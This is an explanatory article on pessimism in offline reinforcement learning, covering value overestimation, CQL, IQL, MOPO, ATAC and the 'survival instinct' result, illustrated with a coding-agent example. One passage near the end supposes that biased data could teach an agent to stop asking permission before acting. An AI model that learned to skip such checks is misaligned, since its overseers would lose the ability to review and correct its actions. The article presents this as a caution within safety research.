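# Pessimism in learned values: when it makes AI agents safer and when it misfires

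## What is offline reinforcement learning, and why do learned values run too high?

Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) trains a decision-making program, called an agent, from a fixed record of past behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning the agent acts, observes the result and adjusts, whereas an offline agent tries nothing new until training is over. It will eventually have to judge an action that the record hardly covers, so its designers must decide what it should assume about that action. One answer is pessimism, which in the technical sense means that the training procedure lowers an action's estimated value more when there is less data on it.

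The case for pessimism starts with the fact that, without a correction, learned values tend to be too high. The worst errors are usually where there is the least data.

### The vocabulary, on a single task

At each step, an agent that fixes bugs in a software project can open a file, edit code, run the tests or submit its patch. Each of these moves is an *action*. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, such as the current code and the test output so far. The *reward* is a number that follows each action. Here it is 1 if the agent submits a patch that passes a hidden set of tests, and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one whole attempt, from bug report to submission. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. The *discount*, γ, is a factor at or just below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so with γ = 0.99 a success ten steps away counts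 for about 0.90.

*Value* is the total discounted reward the agent expects from some point on. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. Since the only reward in this task is a 1 for success, Q(s, a) is roughly the chance of eventually passing the hidden tests. For any action other than submitting, it is a *continuation value*, the value of carrying on instead of ending now.

An offline learner has to work all this out from logs. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define this data as a static set of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward and the next state, produced by an earlier "behaviour policy". If the logs came from an older coding agent, a new agent must sometimes act differently to do better, so in training it must essentially answer "what if" questions about actions the older agent seldom or never took.

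How well an agent can estimate an action's value from the logs depends on *data support*. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) counts an action as supported in a state if its share of the recorded choices there exceeds a small threshold. No action is supported in a state that never appears in the logs. If the older agent always ran the tests after an edit, rewriting the build script at that point is unsupported. Uncertainty about the rewrite is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from a lack of data and more data would remove it. Uncertainty about whether a flaky test will fail on a particular run is not epistemic, because more data would not remove it.

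### The Bellman backup

Many offline methods learn Q by *bootstrapping*: they estimate the value of a step from the estimated value of the step after it. The rule for doing so is the Bellman backup. For every recorded transition, the procedure moves Q(s, a) towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · (1 − d) · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, s′ the next state, a′ any action available there, and d the *terminal flag*, which is 1 if the episode ended at this step and 0 otherwise.

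Suppose that in one logged transition the older agent edits a line. The reward is 0 and the episode continues, so d = 0. The procedure looks up its current estimates for the actions available in s′, say 0.40 for submitting and 0.60 for running the tests. It discounts the larger one, so the target for the edit is 0.99 × 0.60, or about 0.59. The procedure then moves a neural network's estimate for the edit part of the way towards that target and goes on to the next transition. It makes repeated passes over the log until the estimates settle.

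In a log entry where the older agent submitted, d = 1, so the second term disappears and the target is just the reward, 1 or 0. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, model this kind of ending as a move into an absorbing state, which always leads back to itself and gives zero reward. The estimate for submitting therefore comes from outcomes in the log, while the estimate for continuing depends on other estimates. This difference can shift the point at which an agent stops.

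### Why the best of many estimates is too high

Suppose that s′ offers ten actions, all with a true value of 0.5, and that each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. Each estimate is unbiased, but the backup uses only the largest, whose error is probably positive. The largest of ten such errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the backup uses an average value of 0.5 + 1.54 × 0.2, or about 0.81, when the true value is 0.5.

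This happens even when the errors are neither normally distributed nor independent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) considers m actions of equal true value, whose estimates are right on average across the actions but not all correct. It proves that if the mean squared error is C, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C / (m − 1)). For ten actions with C = 0.04, that is 0.067, so if the true value is 0.5, the highest estimate is at least about 0.57.

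Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, a name introduced by Smith and Winkler in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The option with the highest estimated value will, on average, turn out worse than estimated. With thirty equally good options, the average shortfall is about two standard deviations, according to the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The ten-action example is somewhat unfair because its actions have equal true values, which makes the problem worse. In a corrected table for three options, Smith and Winkler (2007) give an expected disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations when the options are equally good, 0.54 when their true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 when they are two apart. Expected disappointment is therefore small in a state with one obviously right move, and larger for a half-finished patch with many near-equivalent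 edits available.

High estimates do harm when some actions are overestimated more than others. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that if every value rose by the same amount, the ranking of actions would stay the same, and so would the agent's choices. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt had the standard Q-learning algorithm play roulette. It could bet a dollar in 170 ways, nearly all with an expected loss of about 5 cents, or walk away, which ended the game at $0. After 100,000 rounds of updates on every action, the algorithm valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A slower decay of the learning rate lowered that to about $9.60, still far too high for a losing bet. The value of walking away was not inflated, because that action had no next step from which to inherit an error.

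*The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (2020) shows the same flaw in a smaller game. One move ends the game, the other leads to further states, and neither earns any reward. Early in training, Q-learning chose the move that continued the game much more often.

### How the error spreads, and why it stays

Bootstrapping passes the inflated value back to earlier steps. An edit that leads to the ten-action state should have a target of 0.99 × 0.5, or just under 0.50, but its target is 0.80. Suppose the agent has ten such edits to choose from one step earlier, each with a fresh error of the same size. After this second round of taking the maximum, the best edit appears to be worth 0.80 + 0.31 = 1.11, even though the task's maximum reward is 1.

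Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) wrote this as a recursion in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*. The error in Q(s, a) after a round of training is at most the new error from that round plus γ times the largest expected error at the next step from the previous round. They expect the new error to be especially large for out-of-support actions, because training never fits those estimates to any target. The network still estimates a value for rewriting the build script by extrapolating from other edits in other states, and the maximum can select that value.

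An agent that learns by acting can correct values that are too high. It estimates that the rewrite is worth 1.11, tries it, fails the hidden tests, and lowers its estimate. An offline agent can't make this correction because it learns from a fixed log that contains no rewrite. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise explains that the error accumulates because no new state-action pairs or rewards arrive to correct it.

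Levine and colleagues note that during training, the procedure evaluates Q only at states from the record, so only the next action can be unsupported by it. This is enough to cause the problem, because training pushes the policy toward actions with high Q. If an unsupported action has an erroneously large value, the policy will learn to choose it. After deployment, the new policy's choices can also lead it into states that the record lacks.

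Learned values can be far higher than the returns an agent actually earns. Kumar and colleagues trained a standard algorithm offline to make a simulated two-legged robot run, using data from an expert policy. The trained agent earned negative returns, but its learned values were so large that the paper plots them on a logarithmic scale. Enlarging the dataset did not close the gap, which distinguishes the problem from ordinary overfitting. Additional expert data still contain no information about the actions that experts avoid.

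Methods that reduce overestimation online work poorly offline. Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, one to pick the best action and the other to evaluate it, so that a chance overestimate in the first does not inflate the action's estimated value. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that it gave more accurate values on Atari games and much higher scores on several of them. Offline, both sets of estimates come from the same log, so neither includes evidence about actions missing from it. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) rates such methods as only slightly helpful.

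Learned values can also be wrong where data are plentiful. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an artificial "combination lock", a chain of hundreds or thousands of states with one correct action in each, and gave the learner data covering all of it. Errors in the learned values still grew with distance from the end of the episode. Backups that spanned 64 steps at a time, and so chained far fewer estimates together, did much better than one-step backups, whereas a larger network or a lower learning rate helped little. The paper also tested four standard offline methods on four simulated robotics tasks with up to a billion transitions, and no method solved all four. Part of the error in a long software task would presumably be of this kind, which a penalty on thin data does not address.

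### Pessimism, risk aversion and behaviour constraints

Three kinds of caution have similar names, but an example with two actions is enough to distinguish them. Suppose the software task awards partial credit. A narrow patch always scores 0.5, while a full rewrite of the module scores 1 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest. The log contains 200,000 attempts, including 10,000 rewrites.

*Pessimism* about ignorance subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each estimate, so that the agent maximises something like Q(s, a) − α · u(s, a), where u measures epistemic uncertainty and α sets the strength of the penalty. With ten thousand rewrites in the log, the average of 0.6 is known quite precisely, so the penalty is negligible and the agent rewrites. If the log held only three rewrites, all successful, the raw estimate would be 1, but the penalty would be much larger, and a pessimistic agent might well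 choose the patch.

*Aversion to known risk* is a dislike of spread in the outcomes. A sufficiently risk-averse agent prefers the certain 0.5 to the gamble that averages 0.6. It still does after ten million recorded rewrites, because its choice never depended on uncertainty about the odds.

A *behaviour constraint* keeps the new policy close to the one that produced the data. The older agent patched in 95% of cases, so a tightly constrained successor mostly patches too, even though rewriting did better on average in the log. In an extreme case described by Levine and colleagues, the behaviour policy acts uniformly at random. The data then cover every action, so there is little risk from unsupported ones, but a constraint that keeps the new policy's probabilities close to the old ones still forces it to act nearly at random. Kumar and colleagues therefore proposed a looser rule that excludes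 actions the behaviour policy hardly ever took and leaves the choice among the others free. This is closer to pessimism because it rules out actions for lack of data, rather than penalising every action that was less common.

These ideas are easy to confuse. Ni and colleagues describe imitation, policy constraints, pessimistic values and uncertainty penalties as forms of one dominant principle in the field, "conservatism", and all of them can lead an agent to decline the same strange action. But more data reduces pessimism, does not change risk aversion, and loosens a behaviour constraint only if the data comes from a policy that behaved differently.

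The safety appeal of pessimism is clearest in medicine, where trial and error harms people. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, argues that nobody should deploy a policy learned from hospital records without certifying, to a stated level of confidence, that it improves on existing practice. Pessimistic estimates suit that requirement because they rate an action highly only when the data support it. The designer also doesn't have to list every dangerous action in advance. For example, if no logged agent ever disabled the project's access controls, disabling them is penalized even if nobody thought to forbid it.

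But the penalty depends on how unfamiliar an action is, not how harmful it is. Ni and colleagues stress that actions outside the data have not been shown to be bad, and some of them may be the best available. Harmful actions can also be familiar, which matters at least as much for safety. If the older agent took a harmful shortcut thousands of times, that shortcut is well represented in the data, and a penalty on unfamiliar actions does not discourage it.

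## How is pessimism built into a learned value, and what does it guarantee?

The simplest way to make an estimate pessimistic is to subtract an amount that shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose that at one point in the software task, the log contains 100 narrow patches with an average score of 0.60 and 4 full rewrites with an average score of 0.80. An agent that trusts the averages will choose a rewrite. A pessimistic agent might first subtract 1/√n from each average, where n is the number of trials. This lowers the estimate for a patch to 0.50 and the estimate for a rewrite to 0.30, so the agent chooses a patch. If the averages stayed the same, the agent would prefer a rewrite once the log contained 12 of them.

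The penalty has a square root because the random error in an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the penalty takes four times the data. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the true mean is within 1/√n of the observed average with at least 73% confidence. For 95% confidence, the penalty has to be about 1.36/√n, which lowers the two estimates to 0.46 and 0.12.

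If the averages happen to be right, the pessimistic agent gives up 0.20 by patching. The argument for accepting that loss is the optimizer's curse, which is strongest where trials are few. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, illustrate this with a set of actions that are all worth zero, so their observed averages are pure noise. The noise is ten times as wide for an action with one trial as for an action with a hundred, so an agent that picks the highest average may pick an action only because it has few trials in the log.

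### Subtracting a penalty at every step

Pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), the algorithm that Jin, Yang and Wang propose, extends this rule to tasks with many steps. It starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step it computes

Q̂(s, a) = estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − Γ(s, a)

where Γ is the uncertainty penalty. It then clips the result so that it is neither negative nor larger than the reward still available, picks the action with the highest Q̂ in each state, and passes that value back to the step before. The value of an action therefore already includes the penalties on the steps that follow. An edit that the log covers well still loses value if it leads to states that the log hardly covers.

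The penalty is the exploration bonus of ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracted instead of added. An agent that can experiment adds the bonus so that it tries unfamiliar actions and learns about them.

With few enough states and actions to count visits to each, Γ can have the same form as in the example. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) uses a penalty proportional to H/√n, where H is the number of steps in an episode and n counts visits to that state and action at that step. In larger problems no state may ever recur exactly. Jin and colleagues handle one such case, in which rewards and transitions are linear in a known list of features φ(s, a). Their penalty is

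Γ(s, a) = β · √( φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a) )

where the matrix Λ adds up the features of every recorded action and β sets the strength. The penalty is large when an action's features point in a direction that is rare in the log. An edit to a new file can thus count as familiar if its features resemble those of earlier edits, even though nobody ever made that exact edit.

The theory requires the penalty Γ to be *valid*, meaning that with a chosen probability, say 95%, Γ is at least as large as the error in the estimated backup at every state, action and step simultaneously. The reward part of the penalty grows slowly with the number of state-action pairs it must cover. For rewards between 0 and 1, the formula in *Bayesian Conservative Policy Optimization (BCPO)* (Chatterjee, 2026) gives about 2.3/√n for 1,000 pairs and about 3.0/√n for a million.

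### Why only one path needs data

A valid penalty leads to a guarantee in a few lines. Let B(s, a) be the backup that PEVI would compute if it knew the environment exactly: the true expected reward, plus the true average of the learned value at the next state. The estimated backup differs from B by at most Γ in either direction, and PEVI then subtracts Γ, so

B(s, a) − 2Γ(s, a) ≤ Q̂(s, a) ≤ B(s, a).

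The right-hand inequality means that the learned value of an action never exceeds the true expected sum of its immediate reward and the learned value at the next step. Applying this from the last step back to the first shows that the learned policy earns, on average, at least its learned value. In symbols, V̂ ≤ V(π̂), where V̂ is the learned value at the start and V(π̂) is the learned policy's true value.

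The left-hand inequality allows a comparison with any other policy π. In each state PEVI takes the action with the highest Q̂, so V̂ at that state is at least Q̂ for whatever action π would have taken, which in turn is at least B − 2Γ. Following π from the first step to the last, each step costs at most another 2Γ. So V̂ at the start is at least V(π), minus twice the sum of the penalties that π meets on the way. Combining the two results gives

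V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ 2 · (expected sum of Γ along the path of π).

Jin and colleagues prove this for the best possible policy, and Jiang and Xie show that it holds for any comparison policy.

Suppose a good policy for the software task takes ten steps, and the log contains each of them 10,000 times. With a penalty of 1/√n, each step contributes 0.01, so the learned policy earns at most 2 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.20 less than the good one. If the log had only 4 examples of one step, the bound would be 2 × (0.09 + 0.50) = 1.18. An agent can earn at most 1, so this bound would not guarantee anything about how the learned policy compares with the good one. The same method would still give a useful guarantee relative to a more ordinary policy whose steps all appear often in the log.

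The main benefit of pessimism is that the bound does not include the penalties along the learned policy's own path. Without pessimism, the loss also depends on errors along that path, and the learner tends to choose paths whose values are overestimated. A guarantee then requires good data on every policy the learner might choose, which Jiang and Xie call *all-policy coverage*. A task with ten choices at each of ten steps has ten billion paths, so no realistic log could provide this coverage. With pessimism, the guarantee requires only *single-policy coverage*, meaning data on the states and actions of one policy worth matching, and nobody has to know in advance which policy that is.

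In the linear case, if the log covers the best policy well, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded episodes. Jin and colleagues prove that no other method can improve on the loss in this case by more than a factor that depends on the numbers of features and steps. The rest of the loss comes from information that the log lacks. Steier notes that when the target policy goes where the log has no data at all, reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

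### What the bound leaves out

The bound limits lost reward, not harm. If the hidden tests do not check security, a patch that passes them but opens a security hole loses no reward, so the bound does not rule it out. Pessimistic training can sometimes produce safe behaviour from a wrong reward, but showing this requires a separate argument.

Values are also averages over episodes. If reward is 1 for success and 0 for any failure, an agent with a learned value of 0.95 may still fail one time in twenty, even when that value is a true lower bound. The bound does not distinguish harmless failures from disastrous ones, since both receive zero reward.

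Jin and colleagues assume very little about the data, except that the log comes from the same environment in which the agent will act. If the project switches to a new build system after the log ends, a penalty based on old counts will still be small for actions that were common in the log, even when their effects have changed.

The hardest condition to meet in practice is the valid penalty. Jiang and Xie point out that pointwise error bounds are hard to obtain beyond simple cases such as the linear one. With neural networks, a common workaround is to treat the network's last layer as the known feature list φ and use the linear formula. But the network learned those features from the same data, so the proof no longer applies. Most of the practical methods below either estimate uncertainty roughly or avoid estimating it.

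### Lowering values in the loss function

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) avoids it. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the training loss, so that the network learns low values for unusual actions in the first place. Their main version minimises

α · E[ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_data) ] + ½ · E[ (Q(s, a) − target)² ]

over the states in the log. The last term is the usual one, which fits Q to its Bellman target. The log-sum-exp term is a smooth version of the maximum over all actions, so minimising it pushes down whichever actions currently have the highest values. The term with a_data, an action from the log, pushes recorded actions back up.

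Suppose the older agent always ran the tests after an edit, and the network currently values running the tests at 0.5 and rewriting the build script at 1.1. The first term pushes the rewrite's value down and the tests' value up with equal force. The log contains no rewrite, so the Bellman term has no target to counter the downward push, and the rewrite's value keeps falling as training goes on.

When the log contains every action and a table can store each value exactly, the size of the reduction has a simple form. At each backup, CQL lowers the value of an action by

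α · ( π(a|s) / π_data(a|s) − 1 )

where π is the new policy's probability of taking the action and π_data is its share of the log. In the example with 100 patches and 4 rewrites, a policy that always rewrites chooses an action with a 1-in-26 share of the log, so its value falls by 25α. The value of a policy that always patches falls by only 0.04α. With α = 0.01, the two policies score 0.55 and just under 0.60, and CQL prefers the patch.

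Unlike PEVI's penalty, this reduction depends on proportions instead of counts. With 10,000 patches and 400 rewrites at the same averages, a penalty of 1/√n would favour the rewrite by 0.75 to 0.59, but CQL with the same α would still favour the patch by 0.60 to 0.55. The α needed for a guarantee falls as data accumulate, so a designer can lower it, but the algorithm's loss does not do this automatically. Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL is equivalent to maximising reward in the recorded data minus a penalty for departing from the policy that produced the data, so in practice it is partly a behaviour constraint.

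Under this formula, CQL can also raise some values. If the new policy patches 50% of the time and patches make up 96% of the logged actions, the patch's value goes up slightly. CQL's lower bound therefore applies only to the policy's average value in each state, and the values of individual actions can still be too high. A stricter version drops the term that raises the values of recorded actions. It gives a lower bound for every action, but its estimates are lower than necessary. In both versions, α must be large enough to outweigh the sampling error. Kumar and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the policy CQL learns is at most slightly worse than the policy that produced the data. The margin depends on how often each state appears in the log.

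CQL did well on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets for simulated control tasks. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. On data that mixed random and expert walking, CQL scored 91.1, while the best earlier method scored 2.7. In two large mazes, where success requires combining pieces of different recorded attempts, CQL scored about 15 and all the earlier methods scored zero. On data from a single policy, CQL roughly matched or slightly beat the best earlier method.

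### Ensembles and in-sample learning

Disagreement among the networks in an *ensemble* is a more direct substitute for Γ. These networks learn from the same log but start from different random weights, so they give similar estimates where data are plentiful and extrapolate differently elsewhere. Suppose five networks estimate the value of running the tests at between 0.58 and 0.62, and the value of rewriting the build script at 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2. The average for the rewrite is 0.70, which beats the tests. Taking the lowest estimate for each action instead favors the tests, at 0.58 against 0.30. Subtracting one standard deviation from the average lowers the rewrite's value to 0.38.

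Chatterjee uses the second kind of rule, subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the average estimate, and adds a behaviour constraint. With a multiple of two, the rewrite in this example would be worth only 0.07. The choice of multiple matters, and the ensemble does not determine it.

Ensemble members can also make the same errors, because they share their data and usually their architecture. Kumar and colleagues compared learned values with the returns agents earned on three tasks. CQL's values were below the true returns on all three, but the lowest estimate from an ensemble tended to be too high. An ensemble's lowest estimate is therefore not a guaranteed lower bound on the true return.

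Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids the problem without lowering any values, because it never evaluates an action that is missing from the log. Its backup replaces the maximum over all actions with an *expectile* of the recorded ones, which is an average that gives more weight to values above it than to values below it. If a state has three equally common recorded actions worth 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, their ordinary average is 0.40, while an expectile that weights higher values nine times as heavily is about 0.55. An unrecorded action valued at 1.11 cannot affect the result. IQL then trains the policy to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to those that did better than the expectile.

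This makes the policy cautious through imitation, and the result again depends on the proportions of actions in the log. With 100 patches at 0.60 and 4 rewrites at 0.80, the same expectile is 0.65. If imitation weights each recorded action by e raised to three times its advantage over that figure, the new policy rewrites about 7% of the time, up from 4% in the log. Multiplying all the counts by a hundred leaves the 7% unchanged. IQL thus protects against actions that aren't in the log, but it has no explicit penalty for small samples, and more data in the same proportions doesn't make the policy less cautious.

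### Penalising a simulated world

Some methods learn a model of the environment from the log and train the policy inside it. The danger then is that the agent finds a profitable error in the model, such as a build command that always succeeds in simulation. *MOPO* (2020) lowers the simulated reward instead of the value:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where r̂ is the model's predicted reward, u measures the model's uncertainty, and λ sets the strength. Since value is a sum of rewards, penalties on later steps reduce the value of earlier ones, as in PEVI. The guarantee has the same form too. *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (2023), which applies the method to recommender systems, states that the learned policy's return is at least the best policy's return minus 2λ times the uncertainty that the best policy would meet. This again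 requires u to be large enough wherever the model is wrong.

Accounts differ on what u measures. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is typically the disagreement among several learned models, which reflects a lack of data. But *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) says that in practice u is the largest standard deviation that any one of the models predicts, and classes this as a measure of randomness. If so, MOPO could penalize a flaky test however many of its runs are in the log, which would discourage known risk as well as ignorance.

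MOReL, another model-based method, sets a threshold for how far a simulated step can stray from the data. As Chatterjee describes it, a step past that threshold leads to an absorbing "unknown" state, which the agent can't leave. If that state gives no reward, entering it is equivalent to failing the software task. The agent loses any reward it might have earned afterward, whereas MOPO would let it cross a small gap in the data for a large enough reward.

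### Worst-case return, regret and improvement

Many of these methods approximate the rule of choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable account of the world that fits the data, though "best" can be defined in more than one way.

With a margin of 1/√n on either side, the patch in the earlier example is worth between 0.50 and 0.70, and the rewrite between 0.30 and 1.00, the maximum score. An agent that maximises its worst-case return chooses the patch, because 0.50 beats 0.30. An agent can instead minimise its worst-case *regret*, the difference between what it earns and what it could have earned with the right choice. Patching has a worst-case regret of 0.50, which occurs if the patch earns 0.50 and the rewrite would have earned 1.00. Rewriting has a worst-case regret of 0.40, which occurs if the rewrite earns 0.30 and the patch would have earned 0.70. The agent therefore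 rewrites if it must pick one action. If it can randomise, it rewrites with probability 5/9, which cuts its worst-case expected regret to 0.22.

Jiang and Xie point out, with a similar example, that maximising return and minimising regret are equivalent in ordinary reinforcement learning and differ only under pessimism. Knowing that an agent is "pessimistic" is therefore not enough to tell which action it will take. Neither choice is a mistake about the evidence. The better choice depends on whether the designer worries more about a bad result or a missed opportunity, and for a safety measure it is usually the bad result.

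A third option is to maximise the worst-case *improvement* over a reference policy, usually the one that collected the data. Adversarially trained actor critic (ATAC) does this by alternating two steps. It first selects a critic, which is the value function that makes the new policy look worst relative to the reference policy while still fitting the data reasonably well. It then updates the new policy, called the actor, to score better against that critic. The critic lowers the estimated improvement as far as the fit to the data allows, rather than by an amount set by a formula.

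In the running example, any departure from the old mix of patches and rewrites could be a loss, so this criterion would have the agent keep patching 96% of the time. A policy that copies the old one has an improvement of exactly zero under every critic, so the policy with the best worst case cannot score below zero. If the true value function is among the candidates, this guarantees that the new policy is at least as good as the old one. Jiang and Xie caution that practical versions rely on ordinary bootstrapped updates. These settle the values of later steps before those of earlier ones, so pessimism about the start of an episode has little effect on the later values, and the proof no longer applies.

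### Starting from a low expectation

Bayesian methods can also favour familiar actions without taking the worst case. They start with a *prior*, a belief held before seeing the data, and average over everything that remains plausible afterwards. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) uses this averaging with no penalty, as a remedy for excessive caution. *Conservative Value Priors* (Valdettaro, Li and Faisal, 2026) also averages, but puts the pessimism into the prior by presuming every action is poor until data show otherwise.

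If the prior counts as two imaginary trials that each score zero, the patch's average becomes 60/102, or 0.59, and the rewrite's becomes 3.2/6, or 0.53, so the agent patches. If the prior counts as only one trial, the averages are 0.59 and 0.64, and the agent rewrites. More data always weaken the prior's influence, as they should under pessimism.

For neural networks, the method adds α · (Q(s, a) − μ)² to the usual loss, where μ is the low prior value and the actions come from the current policy. The network fits the data where they exist, and its estimates drift towards μ elsewhere. The added term pulls an unrecorded action's value no lower than μ, whereas CQL can keep pushing it down. The designer can choose a μ that means something in the task, such as the value of doing nothing.

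Valdettaro and colleagues prove that a sufficiently low and weak prior gives every supported action a higher value than every unsupported one, and brings the values of supported actions as close as desired to their true values. The proof covers only environments with finitely many states and deterministic transitions. Its definition of "supported" is also stricter than usual, because the log must contain enough information to work out the action's value. An action can be common in the log and still be unsupported if the recordings stop before its consequences appear.

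A small experiment used four expert attempts at driving an underpowered car up a hill as data. The learned policy reached the goal from all 15 starting points tested, while a standard algorithm without the prior failed. The policy also worked in some places far from the data, although its learned value there remained low.

On 15 D4RL datasets, the neural version averaged 76.9, compared with 67.3 for CQL and 68.9 for IQL. Valdettaro and colleagues took the CQL and IQL scores from an earlier paper. They tuned α separately for each task and chose the best settings by running the resulting policies in the test environment. A designer with only the log could not do that, so part of the advantage may come from the tuning.

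## Why can pessimistic training give safe behaviour even from a wrong reward?

The guarantee for pessimistic value iteration limits how much reward an agent loses, which helps little if the reward is wrong. But a pessimistic agent also tends to stay where it has data, whatever the reward. If the data contain nothing unsafe, this tendency might keep the agent safe even if its reward is wrong. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this claim and tested it by training agents on rewards deliberately made useless.

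The "survival instinct" of the title is a metaphor for a tendency to choose actions that keep the agent inside the data support for the rest of the task. It does not imply that the agent values its own existence.

### How pessimism becomes a constraint

Suppose the older coding agent worked under a supervisor who ended any run in which it was about to change the production database. The log holds thousands of runs, none of which includes such a change. The test results were later lost, so the designer records a reward of 0 for every step. An ordinary learner then has no reason to prefer one action to another. A pessimistic learner gives low values to changing the database and to any recorded steps that tend to lead there, so it still avoids them.

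Li and colleagues write this as a constrained problem. Let r̃ be the reward in the log, right or wrong, and let c(s, a) be 1 for a state and action outside the data support and 0 for those inside it. They prove that the policy from a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm comes close to solving

maximise V_r̃(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ 0

where V_r̃(π) is the value of policy π under r̃, and V_c(π) is the expected discounted number of steps it takes outside the support. Nobody has to program the constraint, because it follows from the pessimism.

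The proof starts from the fact that the log determines the reward only for recorded steps. For other steps the reward could be anything, and a pessimistic algorithm is designed to do well under every possible reward down to some very low floor. One possible reward subtracts a penalty, λ, for each step outside the log. A policy that does nearly as well as possible under that reward cannot take such steps often, because the penalties would lower its score too much.

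As a rough calculation, suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, so their discounted sum lies between −100 and 100. A policy that never leaves the support scores at least −100, and one that takes x discounted steps outside it scores at most 100 − λx, where λ is the penalty per step. If the learned policy scores at least as well as the one that stays inside, x is at most 200/λ, so a penalty of 20,000 limits x to 0.01.

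Safety then requires that every state in the data is safe and that at least one safe policy can stay inside the data for the whole task. If both conditions hold, then with high probability the learned policy visits only safe states, whatever the reward labels are. The people or programs that produced the data need not have acted safely, because a designer can delete the unsafe states afterwards. But if every recorded route passes through a deleted state, no policy can stay inside the remaining data for the whole task, and the second condition fails.

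The guarantee also gives little weight to late departures from the support, because it bounds a discounted average of the probability that the agent has already left. With γ = 0.99, a policy certain to leave at step 1,000 would add only about 0.00004 to that average, so an agent that runs for thousands of steps would need a γ much closer to 1. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis ignores the difficulty of finding a suitable policy. They prove the property for ATAC, MOPO and MOReL, among others, but not for CQL or IQL.

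### When familiar behaviour is also good behaviour

An agent could satisfy the constraint by staying safe and accomplishing nothing. For a wrong reward to produce good performance as well, the data need what Li and colleagues call a *positive bias*. The data are "1/ε-positively biased" for a class of reward labels if, for each label in the class, every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem earns at most about ε less true reward than the best possible policy. When ε is zero, the bias is infinite, and the choice of label within the class hardly affects how well the agent does.

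Data from an optimal policy have an infinite bias, because an agent can stay within the data only by doing what that policy did. *Length bias* is a more surprising case, in which longer recorded episodes come closer to the best possible performance. It arises when somebody stops bad runs early, and it can occur even when a poor policy produced the data.

Li and colleagues illustrate length bias with a small grid where a key earns +1 and lava earns −1. Recording stopped whenever the agent touched lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. An agent that imitated the mediocre data failed. Pessimistic value iteration found the key when trained on zero, random or negated rewards, and learned the same policy each time. It treats an episode that was cut short as if the lowest possible return followed, so it favours recorded steps that lead to long episodes, and the longest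 ones ended at the key.

The bias can also work against the designer. If an impatient supervisor had stopped every coding run in which the agent paused to ask permission, the longest runs would be those in which it never asked, and a pessimistic agent would have a reason to stop asking. Li and colleagues warn that when the data are biased against the user's intention, even the right reward will not produce the right behaviour. They add that offline RL can pick up racial or gender bias from its data, and that relabelling the rewards would not easily correct it.

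### Training on useless rewards

The main experiments used ATAC, CQL, IQL, PSPI and the Decision Transformer. PSPI is a close relative of ATAC whose critic gives the new policy the lowest value that fits the data, without comparing it to a reference policy. The Decision Transformer is a sequence model that imitates recorded actions, given a target return, and has no pessimism built in. Li and colleagues trained each algorithm on the true reward, a reward of zero everywhere, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. They trained about 16,000 agents, including the runs used to choose settings, on simulated walking, robot-arm and safety tasks.

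The most striking result came from the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that is rewarded for staying upright and moving forward. An episode ends when it falls or after 1,000 steps. In the hopper-random dataset, where its actions are random, it falls after 22 steps on average. Trained on this dataset with the true reward, ATAC kept the hopper up for 79 steps. When trained with the negated reward, which penalises both staying upright and moving forward, ATAC kept it up for 959 steps.

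Pessimistic value estimates can make a steady loss look better than entering a state the data do not cover. Suppose the negated reward gives the hopper −1 per step. With γ = 0.99, staying up forever has a value of −100. The ATAC implementation allowed values as low as twice that, so the critic could value a state outside the data at −200, which is worse than staying up.

However, the jump from 79 to 959 overstates the effect of the reward. For the wrong-reward runs, Li and colleagues also deleted the recorded falls, which would otherwise have counted as familiar behaviour. When they deleted the falls but kept the true reward, ATAC stayed up for 567 steps, so more than half of the gain came from the deletion. The zero and random rewards gave 714 and 553 steps, neither clearly different from 567 given standard errors above 100 steps.

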